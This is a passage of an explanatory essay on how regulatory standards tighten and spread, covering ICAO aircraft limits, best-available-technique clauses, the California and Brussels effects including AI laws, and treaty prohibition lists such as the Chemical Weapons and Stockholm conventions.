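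The limit did constrain a few old models. About 5 per cent of the passenger aircraft delivered in 2024 failed to meet it, and a Boeing 767 freighter delivered that year exceeded it by 14 per cent. In 2024 Congress allowed Boeing to keep making that freighter for five years past the deadline, but the company later decided to stop in 2027. According to Owen (2025), in *Emissions Technical*, the committee had intended the limit on existing designs to prevent backsliding and remove poor performers, so it may be working as intended.

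In February 2025 the committee proposed stricter CO2 and noise limits, which ICAO's Council adopted on 27 March 2026. From the end of 2031, the CO2 limit for new designs of large aircraft will be 10 per cent stricter, or roughly 14 per cent below the 2028 limit for existing designs. The Airbus A350-900 is already 17 per cent below the 2028 limit. The A320neo is 9 to 11 per cent below it and would fall short if it were a new design. The rules for existing designs tighten in 2035, when most single-aisle jets will have to meet the limit that has applied to new designs since 2020. The A320neo is already below that limit.

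The committee chose to focus on new designs because it can still influence them. But manufacturers choose when to start a new design, and neither Boeing nor Airbus plans a new single-aisle family before the mid-2030s. Before the first standard, the ICCT projected that a rule for new designs alone would cover about 5 per cent of the world's fleet in 2030, compared with 55 per cent for a rule covering every new aircraft. Hameed and Rutherford wanted a limit 15 per cent stricter for all new aircraft from 2032. They concede that a rule for new designs can be too strict, because a manufacturer that cannot meet it may keep building old designs.

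### Why the car limits went further

Congress could act alone because carmakers needed American buyers. ICAO needs broad agreement among governments, some of which want to protect a manufacturer or an airline with older aircraft. In 1995 its committee recommended cutting the NOx limit by a further 16 per cent. FlightGlobal reports that some states rejected the plan because they feared airports would restrict aircraft that didn't meet the new limit, which would lower the resale value of those aircraft. The committee agreed on a softer version in 1998, with allowances for high-pressure engines.

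ICAO's members may adopt stricter limits of their own, so international rules do not fully explain the caution. Twelve American states and several environmental groups sued to make the EPA adopt stricter CO2 limits for aircraft, but lost in the D.C. Circuit's *State of California, et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2023). The court noted that Congress had ordered the EPA to seek the greatest achievable reduction from motor vehicles, but had only told it to issue aircraft standards "from time to time". It accepted the EPA's argument that matching ICAO would protect American manufacturers from a competitive disadvantage and preserve international cooperation, since foreign regulators controlled almost three-quarters of the emissions. It also noted that every ICAO emission standard so far had been technology-following.

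The two systems also use different evidence. In the 1970s the EPA could hear from catalyst makers, who wanted to sell their product, as well as from carmakers who said it would not work. It could rely on forecasts, though the same appeals court made this harder in 1973. The judges sent back the agency's first refusal to delay the targets, partly because they thought wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one. ICAO's committee starts from aircraft that exist or are nearly ready. One of the two models it used for the 2025 proposals assumed that a class of aircraft would stay as it was if no aircraft in it could meet a limit. This left out the possibility that a deadline might lead someone to design a better aircraft, so the strictest CO2 limit appeared to save less than some weaker ones.

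ICAO asks independent experts what technology could achieve. ICAO's *Local Air Quality* (2016) describes non-binding NOx goals that one such panel set for 10 and 20 years ahead. Apart from lobbying, ICAO's committee has good reasons to be cautious. An engine failure is usually more dangerous in an aircraft than in a car, and manufacturers may build one aircraft design for decades.

A new aircraft design that misses ICAO's limit cannot get a certificate for international sale, which is a stronger penalty than most treaties have. Under the Clean Air Act, carmakers faced fines of up to $10,000 for each car that broke the limits, several times the price of many new cars. Fining the whole industry at that rate would have shut it down, so the threat was hard to believe, and the companies got their extensions. The interim limits worked better because the EPA could enforce them without stopping production.

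Supersonic aircraft may be an exception to ICAO's usual practice. No supersonic airliner is in service, so the committee had no current fleet on which to base its limits. Under rules adopted in March 2026, new supersonic designs must meet the 2017 noise limits for subsonic jets from 2029. Rutherford expects this to require new kinds of engine and noise control, and says it could raise fuel use by up to 40 per cent compared with meeting the limits that applied to Concorde.

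## Can a rule tighten itself by pointing to the best available technique?

ICAO has to agree on a new number each time it tightens a limit. Some laws avoid this by naming a benchmark that moves. A law can require a factory to emit no more of a pollutant than it would with the best filter in practical use, rather than setting a fixed number of tonnes. If that filter leaves 60 tonnes today and a better one in ten years leaves 30, the factory's limit halves without another vote in parliament.

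Heselhaus (2024), in *Der Stand der Technik im Schweizer Umweltrecht und die beste verfügbare Technik*, compares clauses that refer to the best available technique in EU, German, Austrian and Swiss law, and sees their speed as their main advantage. In principle, an improvement becomes part of the standard as soon as companies can use it. The clauses also prevent an operator with an old permit from claiming a right to the old standard. The drawback is legal uncertainty, because somebody still has to work out what the best technique is.

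### The German grades and the Kalkar reactor

German law has three grades of technology clause. They differ in how far a technique must have spread before the law requires it.

| Clause | When the law requires a technique | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Most specialists accept it and it has proved itself in practice | Construction |
| State of the art | It has worked in operation, even if few companies use it | Factory emissions |
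| State of science and technology | The latest research shows that it is needed, even if no plant has tried it | Nuclear power |

The accepted rules are the easiest to apply, since an official only has to find out what most engineers think, but they lag behind new technology. Applying the state of the art means judging between engineers who disagree. Applying the state of science and technology also means taking a view on unsettled scientific questions. Legislators do not always distinguish the grades clearly. The EU's AI Act, for instance, refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which mixes the wording of the two lower grades.

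Germany's Atomic Energy Act uses the strictest clause. A farmer living within a mile of a planned fast breeder reactor at Kalkar challenged its 1972 construction permit. A regional court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the open wording as a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". The judges reasoned that rigid rules would hold back both technical development and safety, and that officials were better placed than parliament to keep adjusting the precautions.

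In a passage that Heselhaus quotes, the judges also held that the law can demand precautions beyond what is technically feasible today. If a necessary precaution is not yet possible, the authority must refuse the licence. But they accepted a small remaining risk that nobody could rule out with certainty.

Engineers finished the Kalkar reactor in the mid-1980s, but the state government withheld the operating permit and the federal government abandoned the project in 1991. Politics and cost had as much to do with this as new safety research. An open clause lets officials keep up with new knowledge and also act on other motives.

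### How the EU turns "best available" into a number

The EU's 2010 Industrial Emissions Directive covers about 50,000 installations, including power stations, steelworks and large pig and poultry farms. Their permits must reflect the best available techniques (BAT). Heselhaus places BAT at the level of the German state of the art, with costs taken into account. A technique counts as available only if companies in the industry could use it under economically and technically viable conditions.

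For each industry, an EU office in Seville brings together governments, companies and environmental groups. They collect measurements from working plants and compare techniques, and the office writes up the results in a reference document. Government representatives then vote on the document's conclusions, which the European Commission adopts as binding law. The conclusions give the emission levels that plants achieve with the best techniques, usually as a range. National authorities have four years to update permits and ensure that existing plants comply. They can allow emissions above the range only if a plant's location or technical characteristics would make the cost of complying disproportionate to the benefit.

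For large existing hard-coal boilers, the conclusions published in 2017 gave a range of 65 to 150 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre as a yearly average. The directive had set a limit of 200, averaged monthly. But a plant that could reach 90 might still receive a permit for 150. *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024), which revised the rules, criticises authorities for choosing the laxest end of the range and warns that this discourages companies from adopting better techniques.

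Authorities must now set the strictest limit that each plant can achieve, and the operator has to show why the plant cannot reach the strict end of the range. The plant in the example would get a limit of about 90 if its operator could show that it cannot meet 65. EUTurbines, EUGINE and EUROMOT (2024), trade bodies for makers of engines and turbines, stress that the new text does not always require the lowest figure. Governments had until July 2026 to put the revision into national law, but some existing plants can keep their old limits until 2036.

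In 2020 the Commission reported that emissions of several major air pollutants from the industries covered had fallen by 40 to 75 per cent over about 15 years. The directive and earlier laws probably caused part of the fall, but coal plants were also closing for commercial reasons and because of climate policy.

### The best-performing 12 per cent

The United States turned to a technology benchmark for toxic air pollutants after a health-based rule had produced few limits. From 1970 the EPA had to decide what level of each pollutant would protect the public with an ample margin of safety, which was especially hard for carcinogens with no known safe level. By 1990 it had finished standards for seven pollutants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026). Congress then listed 189 pollutants and told the agency to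 start from the emission levels the cleanest plants were achieving, which are much easier to establish than an acceptable risk of cancer. The EPA has since issued standards for more than 230 categories of source.

Suppose 100 existing plants make the same product. The EPA ranks them by how well they control emissions and averages the best 12. If that average is 10 grams per tonne of product, all 100 must meet it, including any of the best 12 that emit more than that. For industries with fewer than 30 plants, the agency averages the best five instead (EPA, 2015). A new plant must match the best-controlled similar plant. The agency cannot consider costs when it sets this minimum, but it must consider them before requiring anything stricter.

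Even this precise formula was disputed. For kilns and incinerators that burn hazardous waste, the EPA identified the equipment that the best plants used, then set the limit at the worst result from any plant running that equipment properly. The D.C. Circuit rejected this method in *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Envtl. Protection Agency* (2001) because the law referred to what the best plants actually achieved.

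Limits for industrial boilers took even longer. According to EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Major Sources* (2011), the agency issued limits in 2004, a court struck them down in 2007, and the replacement came in 2011, more than 20 years after Congress changed the law. The EPA then proposed further changes with a generous allowance for day-to-day variation. In most subcategories, the calculated minimum standard for new boilers, which should reflect the single best boiler, was looser than the one for existing boilers.

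The 12 per cent rule brings the laggards up to the leaders' level once, but it does not tighten automatically after that. The EPA must review each standard at least every eight years, but courts have held that it need not recalculate the average when it does. If the leaders improve by half in the meantime, the others may not have to match them.

The initial step can still be large. The EPA applied the method to coal- and oil-fired power plants in 2012 and later estimated that their mercury emissions fell by 86 per cent between 2010 and 2017. Cheap natural gas was closing coal plants in the same years, so the rule caused only part of the drop.

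### Japan's Top Runner targets

Japan's Top Runner programme, which began under a 1998 revision of its energy conservation law, recalculates its benchmark. Officials find the most energy-efficient product on sale in a category, add the improvement they expect from new technology, and set the result as a target for all manufacturers and importers. The target year is 3 to 10 years later, according to APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. The official guide, *Top Runner Program* (2015), lists 31 types of product, from cars and refrigerators to windows.

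Suppose the refrigerators on sale use 500, 450 and 400 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. Officials start from 400, expect a further 5 per cent improvement, and set a target of 380 for six years later. Each company has to meet it on average, weighted by the number of units it ships. In the target year, one company ships 60,000 refrigerators that use 350 kWh and 40,000 that use 420. Its average is

(60,000 × 350 + 40,000 × 420) / 100,000 = 378 kWh

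so it passes, although two-fifths of its refrigerators miss the target. Had it shipped equal numbers of each, its average would have been 385 and it would have failed.

If 350 is now the best on the market and officials again expect a 5 per cent improvement, the next target is about 333. If no company had gone below 380, it would have been 361. The company that introduced the 350 model has made its own next target stricter, so the ratchet effect applies here too. Japan partly offsets this with labels that show buyers how each product compares with the target, and with public purchasing rules that use the same standards.

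Actual refrigerators improved by more than this, from 572 kWh a year in 2005 to 326 in 2010, according to bigEE, a website on energy efficiency in buildings. That was a cut of 43 per cent, when officials had expected 21. Across 13 product groups, the average improvement was 48 per cent against an expected 35. The official guide reports that every category beat expectations, but three in its table fell short, including one that improved by 13.1 per cent against an expected 30.3.

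These figures compare the results with officials' forecasts, and a target that companies beat so easily may have been too weak. Refrigerators would also have improved somewhat without the programme. APEC's *Household Appliances in Japan and the Philippines* cautions that the best product on sale may not show what is technically and economically feasible. Officials can also exclude the best products from the comparison. When they set fuel-economy targets for 2015, they left out hybrids because few people were buying them yet.

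Companies have mostly complied despite weak penalties. If a manufacturer misses a target, the economy ministry can publicise the failure and order it to improve. *Energy Efficiency Standards for Japanese Appliances* puts the fine for ignoring such an order at under 1 million yen, a trivial sum for a large company, and attributes the programme's force to the damage that punishment would do to a company's reputation. Another advantage, according to the guide, is that negotiations are shorter when they start from an existing product, whose efficiency is hard to dismiss as impossible.

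### Benchmarks that stopped moving

American water law shows how an open-ended clause can produce fixed limits. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, factories must use the best available technology that is economically achievable, and the EPA turns this requirement into numerical guidelines for each industry. The Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, found in 2022 that the guidelines for about two-thirds of 59 industries were more than 30 years old. Permit writers kept applying the old numbers while treatment technology improved.

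The EPA left its guidelines for power plants largely unchanged from 1982 to 2015. When it revised them, it still named settling ponds, the 1982 technology, as the best available for some stored wastewater, although its own analysis had found that they did little to remove dissolved metals. A federal appeals court threw out that part in 2019, criticizing the agency for presenting an outdated technology as the best available.

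European reviews are also slow. The EU aims to revise each reference document within eight years, but it took 11 years to replace the 2006 document on large power plants, and existing plants then had until 2021 to comply. Those plants could therefore go almost 15 years before having to match a technique proven just after the 2006 edition. In January 2021 an EU court annulled the new document's conclusions because the Commission had used the wrong voting rule, but it left them in force while governments voted again.

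Industry has considerable influence over what counts as available, partly because companies own the plants and their performance data. Greenpeace reported in 2015 that more than half of the 352 members of the EU's working group on large power plants worked for the companies concerned or their lobby groups, some as members of government delegations. Engineers who run the plants know things that officials don't, so excluding them would make the documents worse. Sellers of pollution controls can counter industry's influence, as catalyst makers did in the American car hearings.

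### Following the leader

Critics object that a best-available clause can only require what some company already does. If no company has a reason to adopt a better technique first, the benchmark stays where it is. An industry can also keep the benchmark low on purpose, as the German carmakers' cartel did. And if even the best available technique is dangerous, the clause still permits it.

This is largely true of the 12 per cent rule and BAT, but less true of Top Runner, which adds expected progress to the best product's performance. To look further ahead, the EU's 2024 revision creates a centre to study emerging techniques once they reach about level 6 or 7 on the readiness scale, earlier than the level 8 that ICAO's committee required. But the EU's performance levels for emerging techniques are only indicative, so no plant has to meet them.

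The objection does not apply to the clause in the Kalkar case, which can require a precaution that nobody has yet put into practice and bar the activity until that precaution exists. Such a ban is easier to justify for a reactor than for a country's entire steel industry, and Heselhaus notes that German law reserves the clause for serious threats to life and health.

Lawmakers can also add a test based on harm. In 2015 Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the authorities could demand more than the state of the art from a chicken farm near homes, because its airborne particles might endanger the neighbours' health. The farm had to clean its exhaust air even if it could no longer make a profit there. American law requires the EPA to check, after technology-based limits take effect, whether the remaining pollution poses too great a health risk. Under the EU directive, a plant must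 go beyond BAT if the surrounding air or water would otherwise fail to meet its legal quality standard.

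## Do strict markets pull other countries' standards upward?

Japan's Top Runner targets cover only products shipped in Japan, and the American 12 per cent rule only plants in the United States. Yet a strict national rule can change what companies sell abroad and what other governments require, without any treaty. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state whose car exhaust limits other American states later copied. He was answering the common fear of a "race to the bottom", in which countries weaken their rules to compete for trade.

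Suppose a carmaker sells cars in a strict foreign market and also sells 300,000 a year at home, where the rules are lax. A clean car costs $50 more to build, and keeping a separate dirty version costs $20 million a year. Selling the clean car at home too would add only 300,000 × $50 = $15 million a year, so the company builds only clean cars. Its home rivals can now undercut it by $50 a car, which gives it a reason to ask its own government to impose the foreign limit on everyone. If it sold a million cars a year at home, switching them to the clean version would add $50 million, and the company would keep both versions.

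A strict market therefore pulls other countries' standards upward only when it is valuable enough for foreign companies to meet its rules, when making two versions of a product is expensive, and when those companies gain if their rivals face the same rules. This works best for rules on products, which officials can check at the border, rather than rules on how factories make them.

After the United States adopted its 1970 limits on car emissions, Germany and Britain, which exported many cars, proposed that Europe adopt them too. France, which sold few cars in America, vetoed the plan, according to Saikawa (2013) in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*. In the 1980s Germany pressed for stricter European limits, partly because its carmakers were already building cleaner cars for American buyers.

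### When companies comply and governments do not

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the European version in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). In Vogel's account, other governments end up tightening their laws. Bradford argues that they often don't, and that this may not matter because companies apply the EU's rule worldwide anyway. She calls this the de facto Brussels effect, and uses "de jure" for cases in which governments also copy the rule.

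In *Exporting Standards* (2014), Bradford adds conditions to Vogel's. The large market must have politicians who want strict rules and regulators able to enforce them. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. And companies must find it impractical, for legal, technical or economic reasons, to follow different standards in different markets. An EU directive on scrapping old cars, for example, influenced Japanese and Korean manufacturers but had little effect on American ones, which sold almost no cars in Europe.

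In *Global Policy Spillovers* (2026), Ito, Sallee and Smith measured how far one country's policy can change products elsewhere. In 2009 Japan began paying buyers roughly $700 to $1,500 towards a fuel-efficient car. Among the cars that Japanese companies sold in the United States, the economists compared models also sold in Japan with models that were not. The subsidy improved fuel economy by about 25 per cent in Japan and by almost 9 per cent in the affected American models. Americans buy more cars and drive them further, so for every tonne of carbon dioxide saved in Japan, the policy saved about three in the United States. This policy was a subsidy, but a limit that made companies redesign the same cars could spread in the same way.

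### Two tests on car exhaust limits

Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, tested whether governments follow the standards of their export markets. They scored the exhaust limits of up to 147 developing countries in 2008 from 0 (no limits or very weak ones) to 4 (equivalent to the EU's Euro 4 standard). They then measured each country's exports of cars and parts, giving more weight to exports to strict markets.

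Countries with more of these exports had stricter limits, even after the researchers allowed for income and the number of cars on the road. An increase of one standard deviation in these exports raised the odds of a limit one level stricter by 90 per cent, enough to turn a one-in-three chance into roughly an even one. The same increase in foreign investment in the car industry raised the odds by 45 per cent. When Perkins and Neumayer followed countries from 1993 to 2008 and compared each with its own past, the link with exports held but the link with investment did not, though they had poor data on investment over time.

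Saikawa studied when countries adopted their first comprehensive limits on car emissions, using data on 129 countries from 1980 to 2000. Only the United States and Japan had such limits in 1976, but 46 countries had them by 2000 and 67 by 2009, and none had repealed them. In any one year, only about 1 per cent of the countries without limits adopted them. Saikawa's main estimate implies that a country sending all its car exports to regulated markets had about six times the odds of adopting limits as a country sending none there. Countries that exported cars to few markets and held small shares of those markets also adopted limits sooner, which Saikawa attributes to pressure from rival exporters. Pollution, with carbon dioxide from transport as a proxy, had no detectable effect on adoption.

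Saikawa's interviews in China support the proposed mechanism. Companies that already had the technology lobbied for European limits, and the government adopted them in 2000 despite opposition from other domestic manufacturers. But China also wanted to build up its car industry. A government with that aim might both tighten its limits and seek customers in rich countries, so exports may not explain all of the statistical link.

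Both studies measure laws rather than air quality, and many countries that copied the Euro limits also copied their unrealistic laboratory test. The studies show followers catching up with a leader, but Vogel's mechanism does not make the leader tighten its own limit.

A country whose standards move too far ahead of others' may lose some influence. Dechezleprêtre, Neumayer and Perkins examined patents for exhaust technology from 1992 to 2007 in *Environmental regulation and the cross-border diffusion of new technology* (2015). More of this technology flowed between two countries when their standards became closer, and strictness alone did not have the same effect.

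### Factories, old cars and angry governments

A customs officer can test a car's exhaust but cannot tell from a steel bar how much smoke the mill produced. Import restrictions based on production methods have also been hard to defend under trade law. In 1991 an international trade panel ruled against an American ban on Mexican tuna, partly because the ban concerned how crews caught the fish rather than the fish itself.

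California's influence looks much weaker outside car standards. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, analysed American states' spending on pollution control from 1977 to 1994 and found that California played at best a minor role. But the distinction between products and processes is not absolute. California bars the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows, wherever the farm is, and the US Supreme Court upheld that law in 2023. Perkins and Neumayer also cite a study in which developing countries that were more open to trade were earlier to adopt process standards for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides.

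Strict limits on new products can leave poorer countries with older ones. The UN Environment Programme reported in 2020 that the EU, Japan and the United States exported 14 million used cars, vans and minibuses between 2015 and 2018, about 80 per cent of them to low- and middle-income countries. The studies by Saikawa and by Perkins and Neumayer cover limits on new cars, so an importing country can score well in them even when most of the cars added to its roads are second-hand.

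Large states have sometimes blocked the EU's influence, although Bradford expects other governments to be able to do little about it. In 2012 the EU began charging airlines for the carbon emissions of all flights to and from its airports. China told its airlines not to take part, and the US Congress passed a law that allowed the government to forbid American airlines from complying. The EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents before the end of the year. It could not rely on foreign airlines to comply, because their own governments were prepared to make compliance illegal.

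### How far the EU's AI rules have spread

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) forecasts which parts of the EU's draft AI Act would spread. Much of its reasoning concerns how early in development a company has to make a change. If a rule affects the training data, serving Europe separately may mean training a second model, so the company has a reason to sell the compliant model everywhere. If a rule requires just an on-screen notice, the company can show it only to Europeans. Tesla, for example, had already restricted its driver-assistance software in Europe through an update that left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

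They therefore expected companies to extend the rules on risk management, documentation, accuracy and security to some products sold elsewhere, such as medical devices. They thought companies were less likely to change systems built for governments or local credit markets. They also expected other governments to copy parts of the Act, with China doing so more readily than the United States.

A few governments have copied some of the structure of the EU's AI law. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and contains requirements for transparency and high-risk systems, according to Moore's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Arab News' *Brave new world* (2026) reports that Vietnam's AI law followed in March. But CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that only Peru had passed laws closely resembling the EU's, while Canada and Brazil were drafting them. Canada's bill has since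 died, and Brazil's was still before legislators in May 2026, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *International Regulation*. The newspaper Dawn reports that Japan and Taiwan prefer voluntary guidelines. China has its own rules on registering models and labelling AI-generated content.

Rules that other countries copy are not necessarily good. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* finds significant gaps in how the Act deals with malicious use, and a country that copied the text would copy those gaps too. Bhatti (2026) argues in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* that EU digital rules can hold back poorer countries that feel compelled to adopt them.

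The evidence on companies is thinner. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Of those that mentioned the Act in their disclosures, 47 per cent were headquartered outside the EU. The foundation calls this a Brussels effect that is visible but "not yet broad-based". I would read less into it, because an American company that sells in Europe has to follow the Act there anyway. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates this direct legal reach from the other things people call a Brussels effect. The figure does not show what these companies do for customers in Texas or India. The Act's toughest rules had also not taken full effect when the foundation published its analysis in July 2026.

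Some companies have kept products out of Europe instead. In 2024 Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones, citing the EU's competition rules for digital markets, and released them there in 2025. Meta's licence for Llama 4 bars individuals and companies based in the EU from using the models directly. These disputes mostly concerned competition and privacy law rather than the AI Act, but they show that software companies can separate markets more cheaply than carmakers can. Apple's later release also suggests that companies find it hard to give up the European market for long.

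Washington has become openly hostile to the EU's digital rules. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes American politicians treating the EU as a regulator that targets American firms. A government that fears American tariffs may hesitate to copy a European law even if its own companies would not mind.

### California, New York and Washington

American states are a closer parallel to Vogel's original case. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's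 law. The rewritten version dropped the ban, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

California's law therefore spread, but it mostly weakened New York's bill. Vogel's mechanism gives companies a reason to want the same rule everywhere, and they may be just as happy to get it by weakening the stricter proposal. California's text had also become an obvious compromise for New York's negotiators.

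The federal government can stop this process. For cars, the Clean Air Act lets California apply for permission to set its own limits and lets other states copy them. In 2025 Congress revoked California's permission for several of its newest vehicle rules, and California sued. AI laws have no such arrangement. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In a December executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. Although an executive order cannot repeal state laws, it can make legislators in other states less willing to copy them.

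### Whether a ban spreads like a product standard

Siegmann and Anderljung expected that companies would not follow most of the AI Act's bans outside Europe. A company that has built a safer product for Europe may save money by selling it everywhere, but one that obeys a ban by not selling in Europe has no safer version to sell and can carry on elsewhere as before.

They allowed for two exceptions. A company might redesign a product to avoid a ban, as a social media platform might if the ban on manipulative techniques threatened its recommendation system. A ban could also make a practice disreputable abroad, so that companies fear for their reputations if they continue it.

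The exception for products that can be redesigned can be important. Perkins and Neumayer describe how Germany, the main buyer of Indian leather goods, restricted certain chemicals in them, and India then banned the import and production of those chemicals. Tanners could still make leather without them, so the ban worked as a product standard. A ban on an ingredient can spread through trade much more easily than a ban on a whole activity. Where this market pressure is absent, governments can create it, as they did in the ozone treaty by restricting trade with countries that had not joined.

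Legislators can copy bans directly, and Siegmann and Anderljung thought this was the more likely route. The record is mixed. South Korea's law shares parts of the EU's approach but has no list of banned uses. Texas passed a law in 2025 that forbids government agencies to use AI for social scoring. The ban required little change, since no Texas agency was known to be doing this.

The Global Call's example red lines would spread in different ways. A rule that people must be able to immediately shut down an AI system resembles a product standard, because a company could build that ability into the version it sells everywhere. A ban on mass surveillance mainly restrains governments, which do not need access to a foreign market to watch their own citizens. A ban on systems that improve themselves without human authorisation would be a rule about production, because it would apply largely to work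 inside AI companies. A foreign regulator inspecting the finished model might not be able to tell whether the company had broken the rule.

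## How do prohibition lists grow, and why do some never change?

Markets do little to spread a ban on a whole activity, so governments that want the ban to cover more have to extend it themselves. Many treaties make this easier by setting out the parties' obligations in the main text and listing what those obligations cover in an annex. The parties can then change the annex without renegotiating the treaty.

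Under the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, a change to the annexes took effect much faster than an amendment to the treaty itself. In September 1995 the parties adopted an amendment that bans rich countries from sending hazardous waste to poorer ones. It entered into force 24 years later, in December 2019, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). In May 2019 the parties changed the annexes to require exporters of certain plastic wastes to get the importing country's consent, and this took effect 20 months later, in January 2021. The export ban required more of governments, so the procedure explains only part of the difference in time.

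Negotiators still have to decide what happens when a party objects to a new entry. The table compares four treaties. The Stockholm Convention covers persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that break down slowly and travel far. The Rotterdam Convention covers trade in hazardous chemicals. CITES covers trade in endangered animals and plants, not a technology, but its parties have the longest experience of changing a list by vote.

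| Treaty | Effect of a listing | Votes needed | Options for a party that disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declarations, inspections and, for the most dangerous chemicals, a cap on holdings | Two-thirds, if consensus fails | Comply or leave the treaty |
| Stockholm Convention | An end to production and use, or restrictions on them | Three-quarters, if consensus fails | Opt out for that chemical |
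| CITES | A ban on commercial trade, or a permit requirement | Two-thirds | Enter a reservation for that species |
| Rotterdam Convention | Exporters must respect each importing country's decision | No vote possible | Block the listing |

### The first change to the chemical weapons schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not a list mentions it. The treaty's three lists, called schedules, identify the chemicals that are subject to verification measures. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin. A country may hold at most one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment.

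In 2018 attackers in England poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. The treaty already prohibited the attack, but none of its schedules listed the agent. That October, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of these chemicals to Schedule 1.

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the procedure for changing the treaty's lists of chemicals. A council of 41 states examines the proposal, and its recommendation stands unless a party objects within 90 days. If one does, the proposal goes to a conference of all the parties. They seek consensus, but if another 24 hours of talks do not produce it, two-thirds of those voting can decide. The change binds every party 180 days after the official notice, without ratification or an opt-out. By contrast, a single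 negative vote defeats an amendment to the main text.

The council recommended the three countries' proposal in January 2019, and Russia objected. Russia had made a rival proposal to add five families, according to the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019). Many council members accepted the first four families but doubted that the fifth met the criteria, and the council rejected Russia's proposal in February. Burundi objected to that decision, so both proposals went to the full conference. Russia then revised its fifth group, and the American and British delegations reacted positively. On 27 November the conference adopted both proposals by consensus, according to the TribLive article *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list*. Together they added four entries to Schedule 1.

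Russia had several reasons to give way. It got part of what it wanted, and the listing did not outlaw any weapon that had been legal before. It also would probably have lost if the conference had voted. In June 2018 the parties had voted 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) identify who had carried out chemical attacks.

The parties had been able to use this procedure since the treaty took effect in 1997, but they had never before updated the schedules, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The schedules change only if a government proposes it, and the general ban made additions less urgent. Some governments also feared that publishing the structures of Novichok agents would help others make them.

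### How Stockholm went from 12 chemicals to 37

The Stockholm Convention's parties have added chemicals much more often. They listed 12 when they adopted the treaty in 2001 and had listed 37 by 2025.

Any party can propose a chemical. A committee of 31 government-nominated experts first checks whether the chemical persists in the environment, builds up in living things, travels long distances and does harm. The committee then writes a fuller risk assessment. Finally, it considers the available substitutes and their costs, and recommends whether the parties should list the chemical.

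In 2021, the UK nominated medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which manufacturers add to PVC flooring and window frames. According to Defra's *Persistent organic pollutants POPs policy information*, the committee completed the first check in January 2022, the risk assessment in September 2022 and the review of substitutes in October 2023, and the parties agreed to the listing in May 2025. A related group, the short-chain paraffins, had been before the committee for ten years.

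The parties almost always decide by consensus, but if consensus fails, three-quarters of those voting can list a chemical. They first voted this way in 2015, when India opposed the listing of pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative. India lost the vote but took on no new obligation, because it had declared when it joined that no new listing would bind it until it ratified that listing. China and some other parties made the same declaration, and parties that didn't can opt out of a listing within a year of the official notice. In 2020 India agreed to accept the listings of seven chemicals added between 2009 and 2015, but not that of pentachlorophenol.

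The count of 37 therefore overstates how much the treaty has changed conduct. The original 12 are also a poor measure of how much it demanded at first, because manufacturers had already abandoned most of them. Recent additions are more demanding, since many industries still use the chemicals, but governments have insisted on exemptions in return. The parties agreed in 2025 to eliminate the insecticide chlorpyrifos with 22 exemptions, according to Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention*. The expert committee had considered many of the exemptions that governments requested that year unnecessary. The EU asked other parties to stop requesting exemptions so late, although an observer recalled that the EU itself had sought defence exemptions for the paraffins.

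The parties sometimes list a chemical without exemptions, as they did in 2022 with PFHxS, one of the "forever chemicals" used in stain-resistant coatings. Most exemptions expire, so a weak listing can become stricter without another decision. But the parties can also extend them. South Korea obtained four more years, until 2030, for certain fire-fighting foams.

In 2025 the parties reopened an existing listing for the first time. Two years earlier they had agreed to eliminate UV-328, a chemical that protects plastics from sunlight, after the airline industry told the committee that it was already switching to alternatives in sealant tapes and adhesives. The industry was wrong, and almost 4,000 aircraft turned out to contain the chemical, though only 8 or 9 grams each. The parties granted a new exemption but insisted that it set no precedent.

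### Wildlife lists and the states that opt out

CITES, a 1973 treaty, lists over 40,000 species. Most are on Appendix II, which allows trade with permits. Appendix I bans international commercial trade in species threatened with extinction. Two-thirds of the parties voting can add a species, remove it or move it between the appendices. Abstentions do not count, so 60 votes to 30 would be enough even if another 60 countries abstained. The change takes effect 90 days after the meeting, except for parties that have entered a reservation exempting them from the new controls on that species.

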